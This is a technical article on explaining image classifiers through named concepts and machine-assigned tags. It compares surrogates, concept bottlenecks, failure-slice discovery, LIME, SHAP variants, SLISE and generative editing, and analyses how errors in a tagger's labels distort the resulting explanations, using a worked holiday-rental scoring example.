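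With 16 categories, the labels matched only 46.2 per cent of the network's predictions, compared with 78.0 per cent for the retrained layer. The match ranged from none of the predictions for seven categories to 93.5 per cent for commercial buildings and towns and 99 per cent for "home or hotel". Adding four unnamed features raised the overall match above 70 per cent, and adding eight raised it above 75. The researchers looked at the pictures for which each unnamed feature was highest or lowest. One group seemed to show castle-like buildings and another seemed to show people eating. Someone could label these properties and add them to the list.

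This gives the rental company a way to discover that "large blue area" is missing, if it can read the scoring model's internal numbers. But fitting the named features first favours them. With "pool" as the only label, the first stage gives it a weight of 0.30, as before, and the second stage can't change that. The remainder then has to add 0.40 for blue photographs without a pool, subtract 0.40 for pool photographs without a large blue area, and add or subtract 0.10 for the rest. The two parts together match every score, but "pool" keeps its weight of 0.30 even though the model responds only to blue. The named part therefore shows how much the labels can predict, and its weights are still associations.

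### A new final layer makes a different model

A concept bottleneck model looks much like a surrogate because it also predicts an answer from named concepts. People sometimes make one from an existing network by keeping its internal features, using them to predict concepts, and training a new final layer on those concepts. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (Akash, Bhusal and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model being explained is then no longer the one in use.

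Even if the two models are each right 90 per cent of the time, they can disagree on as many as 20 per cent of cases, and where they agree they may do so for different reasons. If the rental company replaces its scoring model with the bottleneck model, the new weights become part of how it calculates scores. If it keeps the old model, it has to treat the bottleneck model as a surrogate and measure how well it reproduces the old model's scores.

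Even a bottleneck model in actual use can be harder to interpret than it looks. Ramaswamy and colleagues applied their method to one that identified 200 kinds of bird from 112 concepts, such as the colour of a wing. People's yes-or-no labels for the same concepts could explain only 29.4 per cent of the model's predictions, compared with 26.6 per cent for an ordinary network without a bottleneck. On average, only two of the ten most important concepts for a species in the model's final layer were also among the top ten in the explanation. The model represents each concept as a continuous number, which evidently holds information about the species beyond whether the named concept is present.

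### Naming directions inside the classifier

Akash and colleagues propose a method that names concepts without changing the classifier. It works on one class at a time. For "electric guitar", a language model first generates 25 short phrases, such as "maple neck" and "tuning pegs". The researchers then divide each picture into a grid, typically seven by seven, and draw a small red circle at one position after another. Each time, CLIP measures how well the marked picture matches each phrase. These scores form a table S with a row for each position and a column for each phrase.

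The classifier has its own list of internal numbers for each position, which form a table A. Akash and colleagues look for a table W, without negative entries, such that

A ≈ S Wᵀ.

Each column of W is a direction in the classifier's internal numbers and corresponds to one phrase. CLIP fixes S in advance, so every direction already has a name. Ordinary non-negative matrix factorisation would learn both S and W, and someone would have to name the directions afterwards. To explain a new picture, the researchers keep W fixed and calculate how much of each direction the classifier's numbers for that picture contain. They can then rebuild those numbers from the named directions and pass them to the classifier's original final layer.

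This allows a more direct test than fitting a surrogate to the outputs. The researchers remove the most important directions and see how far the prediction falls, or add them back and see how quickly it recovers. For a 34-layer network and 500 ImageNet classes, their named method scored 0.973 for adding and 0.902 for removing, where higher is better. FACE, the strongest method without names, scored 0.952 and 0.939. On retinal photographs used to recognise eye diseases, the named method did better at removal, with 0.954 against 0.863. When the researchers trained S instead of taking it from CLIP, the removal score on ImageNet fell from 0.902 to 0.507, so the phrases had changed which directions the method found.

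These scores are good evidence that the directions matter to the classifier. They are weaker evidence that the names are correct, because removing a direction has the same effect on the prediction whatever its name. If CLIP responds to the whole guitar when prompted with "tuning pegs", the direction with that name may represent the whole guitar, so someone still has to check the highlighted regions. The method also requires access to the classifier's internals, so a company that rents its scoring model from a supplier would have to use a surrogate.

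### Explaining mistakes instead of predictions

The extended table can also show where a model goes wrong. The target is then a column of errors:

eᵢ = 1 if f(xᵢ) ≠ yᵢ, and 0 otherwise,

where yᵢ is the right answer. This is the one use of the table that needs the true answers. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026) defines an error attribute as a property that makes a classifier much more error-prone within a class: the error rate for cases of the class with the property is far above the rate for cases without it. It takes such properties from medical reports and records as well as from the images.

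Outside facts can be more informative in explanations of a model's errors than in explanations of its predictions. For example, a villa's distance from a motorway can help predict whether the model's score for it is wrong, because guests may dislike the noise and the photograph doesn't show it.

Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2023), in *PRIME*, search for combinations of tags that go with mistakes. A tagging model called RAM first lists what is in every picture. For each class, the researchers drop rare tags and then test every combination of up to four. A combination S counts as a failure mode if enough pictures have all its tags, if

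accuracy(S) ≤ accuracy(class) − a,

and if no tag is superfluous:

accuracy(S without t) ≥ accuracy(S) + b for every tag t in S.

One run required at least 30 pictures and a fall of a = 30 percentage points. The value of b was generally 10 points for pairs of tags, 5 for three tags and 2.5 for four. On 88,400 pictures in 17 classes, the search found 132 failure modes in under five minutes. For example, the classifier recognised 86.2 per cent of apes overall, but only 41.9 per cent of those whose pictures had the tags "black", "hang" and "branch".

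With about 100 tags per class, there are some four million combinations, so a few will look bad by chance. Rezaei and colleagues therefore tested the results on new pictures. Accuracy for apes with all three tags was again low, at 41.2 per cent, compared with 55 to 56 per cent for any two of the tags and 69 to 73 per cent for any one. The full combination was clearly harder for the classifier. However, a tag applies to the whole picture, so "black" might describe the ape or something behind it.

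For the rental company, a mistake might be a score far from the guests' rating. Suppose the model makes this mistake on half of the 140 photographs that have a large blue area and no pool, and on a tenth of all the others. The error rate is then 25 per cent for all photographs with a large blue area and 18 per cent for all those without a pool, but 50 per cent for photographs with both features, so an owner whose house has blue awnings and no pool would have good reason to ask about these errors.

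Other methods group the pictures before describing them. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) tested a classifier of dog breeds by clustering similar pictures and having GPT-5 mini describe what each cluster had in common. The classifier was right for 90 per cent of the test pictures but for only 71 per cent of one cluster, whose description mentioned cluttered backgrounds and blur. That cluster was the worst of nine and contained only 14 pictures, which gives a 95 per cent interval of about 45 to 88 per cent. More than half of the pictures belonged to no cluster. Rezaei and colleagues give a reason to prefer tags. In a collection of celebrity photographs, about a third of the time, two pictures that shared at least five tags were farther apart in CLIP's numbers than two random pictures. A cluster may therefore have no single description that fits.

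Tags can produce too many results to review one by one. In *HiBug2*, Chen, Zhao and Xu (2025) used GPT to choose and assign attributes, then listed combinations of three attributes for which accuracy was at least 20 points below average. They found 1,086 such combinations for a small network that classified five kinds of bear. They also compared the worst tenth of the combinations across different models. The lists overlapped by 86 per cent on average for models that locate cars and pedestrians, which suggests that the pictures were difficult, but by 31 per cent for the bear classifiers. Running a second model on the same pictures is therefore a simple way to tell whether errors come from a weakness in one model or from hard pictures.

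*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaces combinations of tags with whole phrases. A phrase such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person" shows what is hiding what, which separate tags for "bicycle", "person" and "partly hidden" don't. Language models propose the phrases, partly from general knowledge and partly from descriptions of the pictures. A vision-language model then judges whether each phrase fits a particular object. The score c is the probability of "yes", from a softmax over the model's raw scores for "yes" and "no". Schmalwasser and colleagues describe using the probability of "yes" in a similar way to label concepts.

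Zhang and colleagues keep a phrase only if errors become more frequent as c rises. They sort the objects with c above 0.5 by c and calculate the slope of the error rate within a moving window. They keep the phrase if the steepest slope exceeds 0.2. Taking the steepest of many slopes can produce chance findings, but a version using an ordinary rank correlation did about equally well.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on mistakes by models that detect objects, which experts had sorted into 21 known types. Among the ten objects that the method ranked highest for each type, 73 per cent belonged to it, compared with 63 per cent for *HiBug2*. Among the top five, the difference almost disappeared, at 78 against 77 per cent, when both methods used Gemini 2.5 Pro. The method's 102 phrases were much easier to survey than *HiBug2*'s 3,666 combinations of tags. The team report that 74 per cent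 of the phrases matched a known type of mistake, against 36 per cent of the combinations. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the matches, and it had also helped to write the phrases. The test data were also tidier than the rental company's will be, because the team had replaced the models' predictions with the right answers wherever a mistake fitted none of the known types.

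## Fitting an explanation for a single prediction

The owner of the villa in photograph 1 may want to know why that photograph scored 82. A global surrogate explains all photographs with the same tags in the same way, so it can't explain what is particular to this one. Most methods for explaining a single prediction make slightly altered versions of the case, run the model on each and fit a simple model to the results. This works well if the features are the model's inputs. If they are tags, someone has to turn the altered tags back into a photograph before the model can score it, and many different photographs fit the tags "pool: 1, sunshine: 0".

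### How LIME and Kernel SHAP get back to the input

Ribeiro and colleagues designed LIME for features that are parts of the case, such as words or image patches. It explains a prediction in six steps:

1. List the parts of the case, each with the value 1 for "present".
2. Switch a random selection of them to 0, which gives an altered list z′.
3. Turn z′ into a real input, written back(z′) here, by deleting the missing words or greying out the missing patches.
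4. Run the model on this input and save the output, f(back(z′)).
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times, and give more weight to the versions closest to the original.
6. Fit a simple model g that predicts the saved outputs from the lists.

The last step minimises

Σ π(z′) (f(back(z′)) − g(z′))² + Ω(g),

where the sum runs over the altered versions. The weight is π(z′) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the altered version and the original, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. Ω(g) penalises complicated explanations. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues simply set a maximum number of words, chose the words with a Lasso and then refitted their weights without the penalty.

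Step 3 converts the list z′ back into an input for the model, written as back(z′) in the loss. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* points out that this conversion is specific to the case being explained. A list of ones always returns the exact original, although the list alone contains far less information than the photograph. LIME can do this because it keeps the original and only removes parts of it. Removing a smile would require replacing the mouth with a different one, and testing the effect of adding a smile to a serious face would require drawing one.

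If the explanation's features can be mapped back to the model's inputs, the results are direct evidence about the model. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to explain a classifier that distinguished newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94 per cent accuracy. They found that it relied on words such as "Posting", which has nothing to do with either subject. The word appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were about atheism.

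Kernel SHAP, from the same paper as SHAP itself, uses a similar regression to calculate Shapley values. For many sets S of the case's features, it estimates the interventional v(S), filling in the other features from a background sample of other cases. It then fits a linear model to these averages, with a 1 for each feature in the set and a 0 for each feature outside it. If there are M features and s of them are in S, the set's weight in the regression is

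π(S) = (M − 1) / (C(M, s) × s × (M − s)),

where C(M, s) is the number of sets of that size. With four features, each set of one or three gets a weight of 1/4 and each set of two gets 1/8. The empty set and the full set get infinite weight, which forces the linear model to match the average prediction and the prediction being explained exactly. LIME has no such constraint and can miss the very prediction that it is explaining.

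Kernel SHAP has the same problem as LIME when the features are tags. It might combine the tag for a pool from photograph 1 with the tag for dull weather from photograph 2, but the result is a set of tags, and the model can score only photographs.

### Latent SHAP: estimating the missing scores

Bitton and colleagues estimate these missing scores from similar cases, which is why Latent SHAP needs only the outside model h, from photograph to tags. (*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* uses the letter h for the opposite direction.) The paper lists eight phases, which come down to five steps:

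1. Take a background sample of photographs and tag them with h.
2. Make mixed photographs by copying some of the explained photograph's pixels into the background ones. Run both f and h on each mixture, which gives a reference table of tags and scores.
3. Make mixed rows of tags, as Kernel SHAP would. These have no photographs and no scores.
4. Estimate the score of each mixed row as a weighted average of the scores in the reference table, with more weight on rows that have similar tags.
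5. Average the estimates for each set of tags and fit the regression.

In step 4, the estimate for a row z′ is

Σᵢ wᵢ f(xᵢ).

The weights wᵢ are the softmax of the similarities mᵢ = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is now the distance between z′ and the tags of case i. MobileNet applies the same softmax to its raw scores.

For a small example, use the four photographs from the beginning as the reference table, with a second tag for sunshine:

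| Photograph | Score | Pool | Sunshine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 35 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 74 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 58 | 1 | 0 |

Estimating the score for "no pool, no sunshine" with σ = 1 involves comparing that row with all four photographs. Photograph 2 matches exactly, so its similarity is 1. Photographs 3 and 4 each differ from the row in one tag and have a similarity of 0.37, and photograph 1 differs in both and has 0.14. The softmax turns these into weights of 0.40 for photograph 2, 0.21 each for photographs 3 and 4, and 0.17 for photograph 1. The estimate is 56 points, although the photograph that matches exactly scored 35.

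The estimate is so far off because the similarities lie between 0 and 1. The largest weight is then at most 2.7 times the smallest, however different the cases are, which pulls every estimate towards the overall average. Suppose photograph 2 is the only background case for explaining photograph 1. The actual scores would give the pool 15.5 points of credit and sunshine 31.5, which add up to the 47-point difference between the two photographs. The softmax estimates give them 3.6 and 7.3. Multiplying the similarities by 20 before the softmax would largely prevent this. The researchers' software may already do something similar, but the printed formula does not. The printed weight for the final regression also differs from Kernel SHAP's and is undefined when all the tags are present, so anyone programming the method from the paper should use Kernel SHAP's weight.

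Latent SHAP also assumes that the score of a missing photograph can be estimated from photographs with similar tags. This assumption fails when the model responds to something the tags leave out, and changing the weights cannot fix it. Take the earlier scoring rule, in which photographs with a large blue area score 0.8 and all others 0.3, and let "pool" be the only tag. With many ordinary photographs in the reference table and a sharp weighting, the estimate approaches 0.70 for "pool" and 0.40 for "no pool", the average scores of the two groups. Latent SHAP then attributes a difference of 0.30 to the pool in every pool photograph, even one with a covered pool that scored only 0.3. This difference is an association across the whole collection, although the explanation looks like the result of an experiment on the one photograph.

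### How well Latent SHAP did in tests

Bitton and colleagues first tested the method on an artificial problem with a known answer. They trained a logistic regression to take eight numbers and predict whether the first four added up to more than the last four. The features for the explanation were the numbers' eight principal components, weighted sums from which the original numbers can be recovered exactly. Kernel SHAP could therefore convert the features back and compute the correct credits.

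With 200 background cases, the average cosine similarity between Latent SHAP's credits and the correct ones was 0.93 over 500 test cases. When the researchers added a little random noise to the features, the similarity fell to between 0.78 and 0.9. A simpler approach, which calculated credits for the original inputs and then transformed those credits, did very poorly.

Two things made it easier to score well on this test. First, cosine similarity compares only the proportions of the credits, so it would give the maximum score of 1 to the credits of 3.6 and 7.3 in the example, even though they are less than a quarter of the right size. Second, the principal components preserved everything the classifier received, whereas a list of tags leaves out most of a photograph.

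For the celebrity photographs, Bitton and colleagues trained a second network to recognise 39 attributes and used it as h. This network had a similar design to the attractiveness classifier and learned from the same collection, so the two may have shared some mistakes. The explanations also depended on the size of the background sample. For one face, "high cheekbones" was the seventh most important feature with 50 background cases but dropped out of the top nine with 150.

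The researchers checked the overall results against correlations in the human labels. In both, "heavy makeup" was positively associated with attractiveness and "male" was negatively associated with it. This is weak evidence of faithfulness, because a method that picks up associations would reproduce these correlations whether or not the classifier used makeup.

The journal version, *Toward practical human-interpretable explanations* (2025), adds a second test of faithfulness on dSprites, a collection of simple drawn shapes whose size, position and orientation are known exactly. It also applies the method to models for vision, language and cybersecurity, including large language models. These applications show that the method runs on a wide range of systems, but they can't show that the credits are right, because none has an exact way to get from the features back to the model's input that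 could supply the correct credits for comparison.

### SLISE: a line through real cases

Another solution is to stop making altered cases. *Explaining any black box model using real data* (Björklund, Henelius and colleagues, 2023) describes a method called SLISE, which looks for a linear model that passes exactly through the case being explained and fits as many other real cases as possible. It ignores the cases that don't fit.

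A case fits if its error rᵢ, the gap between the model's prediction and the linear model's, is no larger than a chosen tolerance ε. The cases that fit form the subset

S = {i : rᵢ² ≤ ε²},

and SLISE minimises

Σ (rᵢ²/n − ε²) + λ₁ Σ |αⱼ| + λ₂ Σ αⱼ²,

where the first sum runs over the cases in S, n is the number of all cases and αⱼ are the weights of the linear model. The other two sums are penalties on large weights. Each case in S lowers the loss by almost ε², while the squared errors of all the cases in S can raise it by at most ε² in total. Adding one more case is therefore worth about as much as removing every error, so SLISE mainly makes the subset as large as it can.

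SLISE makes the line pass through the explained case by subtracting that case's features and prediction from those of every other case and fitting a model without a constant term. If f returns a probability p, SLISE first converts it to log(p/(1 − p)), which has no upper or lower limit. No practical algorithm can guarantee the best subset for a large table, so SLISE first solves a smoothed version of the problem and then gradually reduces the smoothing. A smaller ε gives a more local explanation. In their tests, Björklund and colleagues chose an ε at which about half of the cases fitted.

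The choice of cases also determines which question the explanation answers. Björklund and colleagues used examples of all the digits to explain why a network classified a handwritten digit as a 2. To explain why it classified the digit as a 2 rather than a 3, they kept only the 2s and 3s, and the important pixels changed. The horizontal stroke at the bottom was very important in the first explanation, so they drew that stroke alone, and the network gave it a 66.3 per cent probability of being a 2. They could test the explanation this way because its features were pixels, which the network receives.

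The rental company can run SLISE on its extended table, with tags in place of pixels. SLISE doesn't need to turn tags back into photographs, because the company already has a photograph and a score for every row. But it can attribute an effect to the wrong feature. For a photograph with a blue pool and a score of 0.8, with "pool" as the only tag and a tolerance of 0.1, the line has to give pool photographs a score of 0.8. If it gives the others 0.3, it fits 800 of the 1,000 photographs, 240 with a pool and 560 without. If it gives the others 0.8 as well, it fits only 380. SLISE therefore chooses 0.3 and attributes a difference of 0.50 to the pool, more than the 0.30 in the global regression, although the model responds only to blue.

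The weight is larger because SLISE has set aside as outliers the 200 photographs that contradict it. For the covered pool that scored 0.3, the best line is flat and fits 620 photographs, so "pool" has a weight of 0. However, SLISE returns a list of the photographs that fit, and the company should look at the ones that don't. The 200 outliers are 60 pool photographs with low scores and 140 others with high scores, and someone who looks at them together may well notice the blue.

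### What happened when SLISE used image patches

Björklund and colleagues also tried SLISE with features that are easier to read than pixels. They combined it with LIME, using LIME's image patches and its greyed-out pictures but fitting the linear model in SLISE's way. They measured *coverage*, the share of real pictures for which an explanation's linear model comes within 0.1 of the network's prediction. The results for handwritten characters were:

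| Method | Features | Fitted to | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLISE | Pixels | Real pictures | 0.700 |
| LIME with SLISE's fit | Patches | Altered pictures | 0.265 |
| LIME, same patches | Patches | Altered pictures | 0.160 |
| SHAP, grey background | Pixels | Altered pictures | 0.320 |
| One linear model for all pictures | Pixels | Real pictures | 0.379 |

The researchers changed the features and the data together, so the fall from 0.700 to 0.265 may not be due to the more readable features alone. SHAP still used pixels and reached only 0.320, which suggests that the altered pictures account for much of the fall, though SHAP also fits its model differently. The patches are also at a disadvantage because they follow the outlines in one picture and may mean little in the next, whereas a tag such as "has a flat base" would mean the same thing in every picture. Björklund and colleagues acknowledge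 that SLISE has an advantage on this measure because it tries to fit as many cases as possible. The score of 0.265 is therefore weak evidence of how SLISE would do with tags.

LIME's linear model doesn't have to match the prediction it explains. In the same experiments, with small patches, it differed from the network's output for the explained character by 0.27 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. SLISE and SHAP match that output by construction.

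Björklund and colleagues write that replacing the model's variables with more interpretable ones may make an explanation less faithful, but that the added readability can be worth it. That seems reasonable for the rental company, whose alternative is a weight for each pixel. Pixel weights are easier to interpret for handwritten characters, which are all centred and scaled alike, so a pixel near the bottom has a fairly constant meaning.

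### A map of all the local explanations

A thousand separate explanations are too many to read. Björklund, Mäkelä and Puolamäki (2022), in *SLISEMAP*, fit a linear model for every case at once and place the cases on a two-dimensional map, so that neighbours have similar explanations. With tags as the features, the method minimises

Σᵢ Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ × loss(gᵢ(zⱼ), f(xⱼ)) + penalties,

where gᵢ is the linear model for case i. The weight Wᵢⱼ is a softmax over minus the distances on the map, so distant cases count for almost nothing. The method chooses the positions and the linear models together, and the user sets the overall size of the map. If it is too small, every case gets the same explanation. If it is too large, each case has no neighbours and its linear model fits only itself.

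In the simplest example, f returns the largest of three numbers and ignores a fourth. SLISEMAP sorts the cases into three clusters, and in each cluster the explanation is whichever number is largest. If two numbers tie for the largest, the case fits two clusters equally well. A single prediction can therefore have several equally accurate local explanations, and a method that returns only one hides the others.

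In *Using Slisemap to interpret physical data*, Seppäläinen, Björklund and colleagues (2023) applied the method to 31,637 organic compounds found in the atmosphere. A quantum-chemical calculation had estimated how readily each compound stays in the air as a gas instead of condensing. The researchers explained these estimates with properties that chemists can interpret but that the calculation doesn't take as inputs, such as the number of times a certain group of atoms appears in a molecule.

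The weights agreed with known chemistry. The most negative ones belonged to groups that form hydrogen bonds, which hold molecules together in a liquid. The map also separated molecules that behave differently, with the typical vapour pressure in one cluster, where carboxylic acid groups were common, about 2,700 times lower than in another. Chemists could already explain these patterns, so the example supports the method, but less strongly for cases where nobody knows the answer beforehand.

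Seppäläinen and colleagues also propose checks that would suit the rental company. One is to shuffle the scores among the photographs, fit everything again and divide the original loss by the new one. If the result isn't clearly below 1, the explanations fit the real scores no better than shuffled ones. Another is to fit the map to two samples that share half of their cases and see whether the shared cases keep the same neighbours. They advise particular caution with cases in sparse parts of the map, where a linear model can fit a handful of neighbours by chance.

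### Building the way back

De Mijolla, Frye and colleagues (2020), in *Human-interpretable model explainability on high-dimensional data*, keep the idea of altering the features and use a generative model to turn the result into a picture. They then calculate Shapley values with

v(S) = E[f(back(z_S, Z_rest))].

The features in S keep their values from the case being explained, the remaining features take values from other cases, and the generative model makes a picture for each combination. The calculation is the same as in Kernel SHAP, except that the features no longer have to be pixels or patches.

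They tried several ways to turn features back into pictures. The Fourier transform rewrites a picture as a sum of wave patterns and is exactly reversible, but its features are frequencies, which few readers would find easier to understand than pixels. A disentangled autoencoder is a network that compresses a picture into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the picture from them. Its training encourages each number to control one visible property, such as the slant of a digit, but a person still has to work out which property that is. For faces, they used STGAN, a network that takes a photograph and a requested change, such as adding a smile, and returns the edited photograph.

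De Mijolla and colleagues need only an approximate mapping from abstract features back to the model's inputs, not the exact one that Bitton and colleagues say does not exist. An editor can add one plausible smile to the original face without accounting for every possible smile. But the credit given to the smile then depends on which smile the editor draws. If the company uses an editor to remove a pool, the model's prediction may depend on whether the editor replaces it with a lawn or a stone terrace.

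De Mijolla and colleagues warn that entangled features distort the explanation. If the editor also brightens the skin whenever it adds a smile, the explanation attributes the effect of the brightness to "smiling". Their charts include a bar marked "unlabelled" for the variation that none of the named features covers. Such a bar would show the rental company when its tags explain only a small part of a score, but neither SLISE nor Latent SHAP has an equivalent.

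### Three photographs with a pool

The methods differ most clearly when the company applies them to the same photographs. Assume the same scoring rule for blue areas, with "pool" again as the only tag. The figures are the difference in score that each method attributes to the pool. For Latent SHAP, they assume plenty of data and a sharp weighting, and for the generative method, an editor that replaces the pool with lawn and changes nothing else:

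| Photograph | Score | Latent SHAP | SLISE | Generative editor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue pool, nothing else blue | 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Small pool in front of the sea | 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Covered pool | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |

The first two photographs have the same tag and score, so no method that uses only tags and scores can tell them apart. Removing the small pool with the editor does distinguish them, because the sea remains and the score stays at 0.8.

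The figures also measure different things. SLISE's weight describes how scores differ with the tag among the cases that fit. Latent SHAP estimates the average scores of photographs with and without the tag, then converts the difference into a credit relative to the background sample, so the credit changes if the company chooses a sample with more pools. The generative method measures how the model's score changes after an edit. That change is an effect of the pool only if the editor changes nothing else.

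The earlier objection to interventional Shapley values, that they run the model on unrealistic cases, also applies to LIME, and to Latent SHAP when it mixes the pixels of two photographs. Björklund and colleagues describe two classifiers that agree on all the real data but behave differently between the real data points. An explanation that relies on inputs from those gaps can give the same feature quite different importance in the two classifiers. The problem is especially clear in particle physics, where an altered collision may violate the conservation of energy. The rental company could avoid it in Latent SHAP by leaving out the mixed photographs and using its 1,000 real ones as the reference table. Pictures from a generative model look more natural than pictures with a greyed-out patch, but they can still contain odd details that affect the score. SLISE avoids the problem because it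 never runs the model on new cases.

In return, SLISE needs enough real cases for the number of features. When Björklund and colleagues ran it repeatedly on handwritten characters with 784 pixels each, the pixels' importance rankings agreed only moderately between runs, with a rank correlation of 0.66. For particle collisions described by seven features, the correlation was 0.999. A thousand photographs with 16 tags should give a result closer to the one for particle collisions, unless some tags are rare. Latent SHAP needed about 200 background cases for eight features in its artificial test. A generative editor needs by far the most data if the company has to train its own. CelebA, the collection of celebrity faces that Bitton and colleagues and de Mijolla and colleagues both used, has about 200,000 labelled pictures.

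SLISE is the sensible method for the rental company to try first, because the extended table already contains all the data it needs and the photographs that don't fit may reveal a missing tag. If the owner of photograph 1 wants to know what the score would be without the pool, the company must edit the photograph and run the model again.

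## What errors in the outside model's labels do to the explanation

In the hand check, the tagger tagged 80 per cent of the photographs that showed a pool and 5 per cent of those that didn't. The surrogate for the invented scoring rule was 0.40 + 0.30 × pool when the tags were correct. With this tagger's tags, the weight for "pool" falls to 0.237 if the mistakes are random, and it can be well above or below that if they aren't.

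### Random mistakes

Here, the tagger's mistakes count as random if they are unrelated to the score. The tagger is then as likely to miss a pool, or to tag one that isn't there, in a high-scoring photograph as in a low-scoring one.

Of the 300 photographs with a pool, the tagger marks 240. Of the 700 without one, it marks 35. So 275 photographs carry the tag, and 87.3 per cent of them really show a pool. Another 725 have no tag, and 91.7 per cent of them really show none. Real pools average 0.70 and other photographs 0.40, so the two groups of tags average

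0.873 × 0.70 + 0.127 × 0.40 = 0.662 for "pool", and

0.083 × 0.70 + 0.917 × 0.40 = 0.425 for "no pool".

The difference is 0.237. To get a general formula, let A be the share of "pool" tags that are right, B the share of "no pool" tags that are right, and D the true difference. The tagged photographs average A × D above the true no-pool average, and the untagged ones average (1 − B) × D above it. Subtracting gives

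observed difference = (A + B − 1) × D.

Here the factor is 0.873 + 0.917 − 1 = 0.79, and dividing by it undoes the shrinkage (0.237/0.79 = 0.30). Sensitivity and specificity give a different factor, 0.80 + 0.95 − 1 = 0.75, which doesn't apply to a surrogate because the tag is a predictor there. It applies when the tag is the outcome, as in a regression that uses the season to predict whether a photograph shows a pool.

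The company drew the 200 hand-labelled photographs at random, so both shares, 48 of 55 and 133 of 145, can be estimated from them. The 95 per cent interval for the factor is wide, from about 0.69 to 0.89, so with sampling error alone the corrected weight could be anywhere between 0.27 and 0.34.

The measured difference shrinks more for rare features. If only 30 of the 1,000 photographs had a pool, the same tagger would mark 24 of them, along with about 49 photographs that had no pool. The factor would be 0.32, and a true difference of 0.30 would be measured as 0.10. A list of features sorted by weight can therefore rank rare features too low, even when the tagger is equally accurate for every feature.

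Random mistakes also lower fidelity. The pool surrogate's R² drops from 0.32 to 0.19, and dividing the weight by 0.79 doesn't restore it, because the surrogate still uses only the faulty tags.

With several features, random mistakes in one column can raise the weight of another. Suppose the pool column is correct, but the "large blue area" column has random mistakes at the same rates as before. The mistakes change the weights from 0.50 for blue and 0 for pool to 0.33 and 0.15. The scoring model still ignores pools, but pools and large blue areas often appear together, so the pool column helps the surrogate predict the score where the blue column is wrong. An owner would read the 0.15 as the effect of having a pool, even though the tagger labelled every pool correctly.

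### A tagger that responds to blue

Now suppose the tagger labels every photograph with a large blue area "pool". It still tags 240 of the 300 pools, but it also tags 140 photographs of sea, sky and awnings. The "pool" column is then identical to "large blue area", and the surrogate is 0.30 + 0.50 × pool, with an R² of 1. The surrogate matches the model's predictions exactly, but it attributes the effect of a large blue area to pools, and the weight it gives them is two thirds too large.

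Dividing by the factor makes the weight less accurate. For this tagger, A is 0.63 and B is 0.90, so the factor is 0.53. The "corrected" weight is then 0.93, even though no two scores differ by more than 0.50.

This is a systematic label error, and the tagger's error rates don't reveal it. The table compares taggers that make different mistakes on the same 1,000 photographs:

| The tagger's mistakes | Sensitivity | Specificity | Weight for "pool" | R² |
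|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Random | 80% | 95% | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Misses only pools without much blue, false tags only on blue photographs | 80% | 95% | 0.43 | 0.62 |
| Misses only pools with much blue, false tags only on photographs without it | 80% | 95% | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Tags every blue photograph and no others | 80% | 80% | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Three of these taggers would give the same counts in the hand check, yet their weights run from 0.19 to 0.43.

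The hand-labelled photographs can still reveal the problem if someone also looks at the scores. One check is to compare the average score of the pools the tagger found with that of the pools it missed. If the mistakes are random, both groups average about 0.70. For the tagger that responds only to blue, the pools it found average 0.80 and the ones it missed average 0.30. The same comparison works for false tags.

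Another check is to give the hand labels to the surrogate that was fitted to the machine's tags. With the blue tagger, R² falls from 1 to 0.15, because the surrogate had relied on something other than pools. With random mistakes, R² rises from 0.19 to 0.31, because better labels help a surrogate that does relate scores to pools.

In practice, errors in machine labels used as predictors push weights both toward and away from zero. Kluger, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction-Powered Inference with Imputed Covariates and Nonuniform Sampling*, ran regressions on real data with some columns estimated by machine learning. The weights were sometimes wrong by a third or more, often not toward zero. In a regression of house prices on income, road length and night-time brightness, estimating the roads and brightness from daytime satellite images made brightness look more important than it was.

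### Random directions in place of concepts

Schmalwasser and colleagues studied label errors in concept bottleneck models that add a concept layer and a new final layer to an existing network. People usually judge such models by their accuracy. To test how much accuracy proves, the researchers replaced each concept with a random direction, which is a randomly weighted sum of the network's internal numbers, and trained only the final layer.

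On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, adding random directions raised accuracy towards that of the network without a bottleneck. Bottlenecks with real concepts, taken from Broden, from a database of general knowledge or from GPT-3, did only slightly better than bottlenecks with the same number of random directions. Tests on birds, on a ten-class version of the photographs and on artificial pictures gave similar results.

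The reason is simple algebra. Suppose a network has only two internal numbers, r₁ and r₂, and the random concepts are

c₁ = 3r₁ + r₂ and c₂ = r₁ − 2r₂.

Together the two concepts determine both original numbers, because r₁ = (2c₁ + c₂)/7 and r₂ = (c₁ − 3c₂)/7, even though neither concept means anything. The final layer can therefore recover the original numbers and use them as if the concepts weren't there.

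A real network has hundreds or thousands of internal numbers, but they tend to vary together. If m underlying quantities s determine all of them, so that r = Us, and P holds the random weights, then the concepts are c = PUs and

r = U(PU)⁺c,

where ⁺ marks the pseudoinverse, a standard way of solving such a system. This needs only m random concepts, which may be far fewer than the network's internal numbers. The exact result assumes that r depends on s linearly. For the more realistic case, in which the internal numbers lie on a curved surface, Schmalwasser and colleagues rely on an existing theorem and need more directions. They also trained a decoder to rebuild the internal numbers from the random concepts, and its error fell as the number of concepts rose.

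A surrogate's fidelity is an equally poor guide to whether its columns are named accurately. The risk of being misled grows with the number of columns and the detail in each. Two hundred raw CLIP similarities can together preserve much of the information in a photograph, whatever phrases head the columns. Sixteen yes-or-no tags preserve far less, which is another reason to use a short list.

### Labels learned from other pictures

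Bottleneck models often learn their concepts from a borrowed collection such as Broden. Schmalwasser and colleagues adapt a known bound to this case:

error on one's own pictures ≤ error on the borrowed pictures + d/2 + s + λ.

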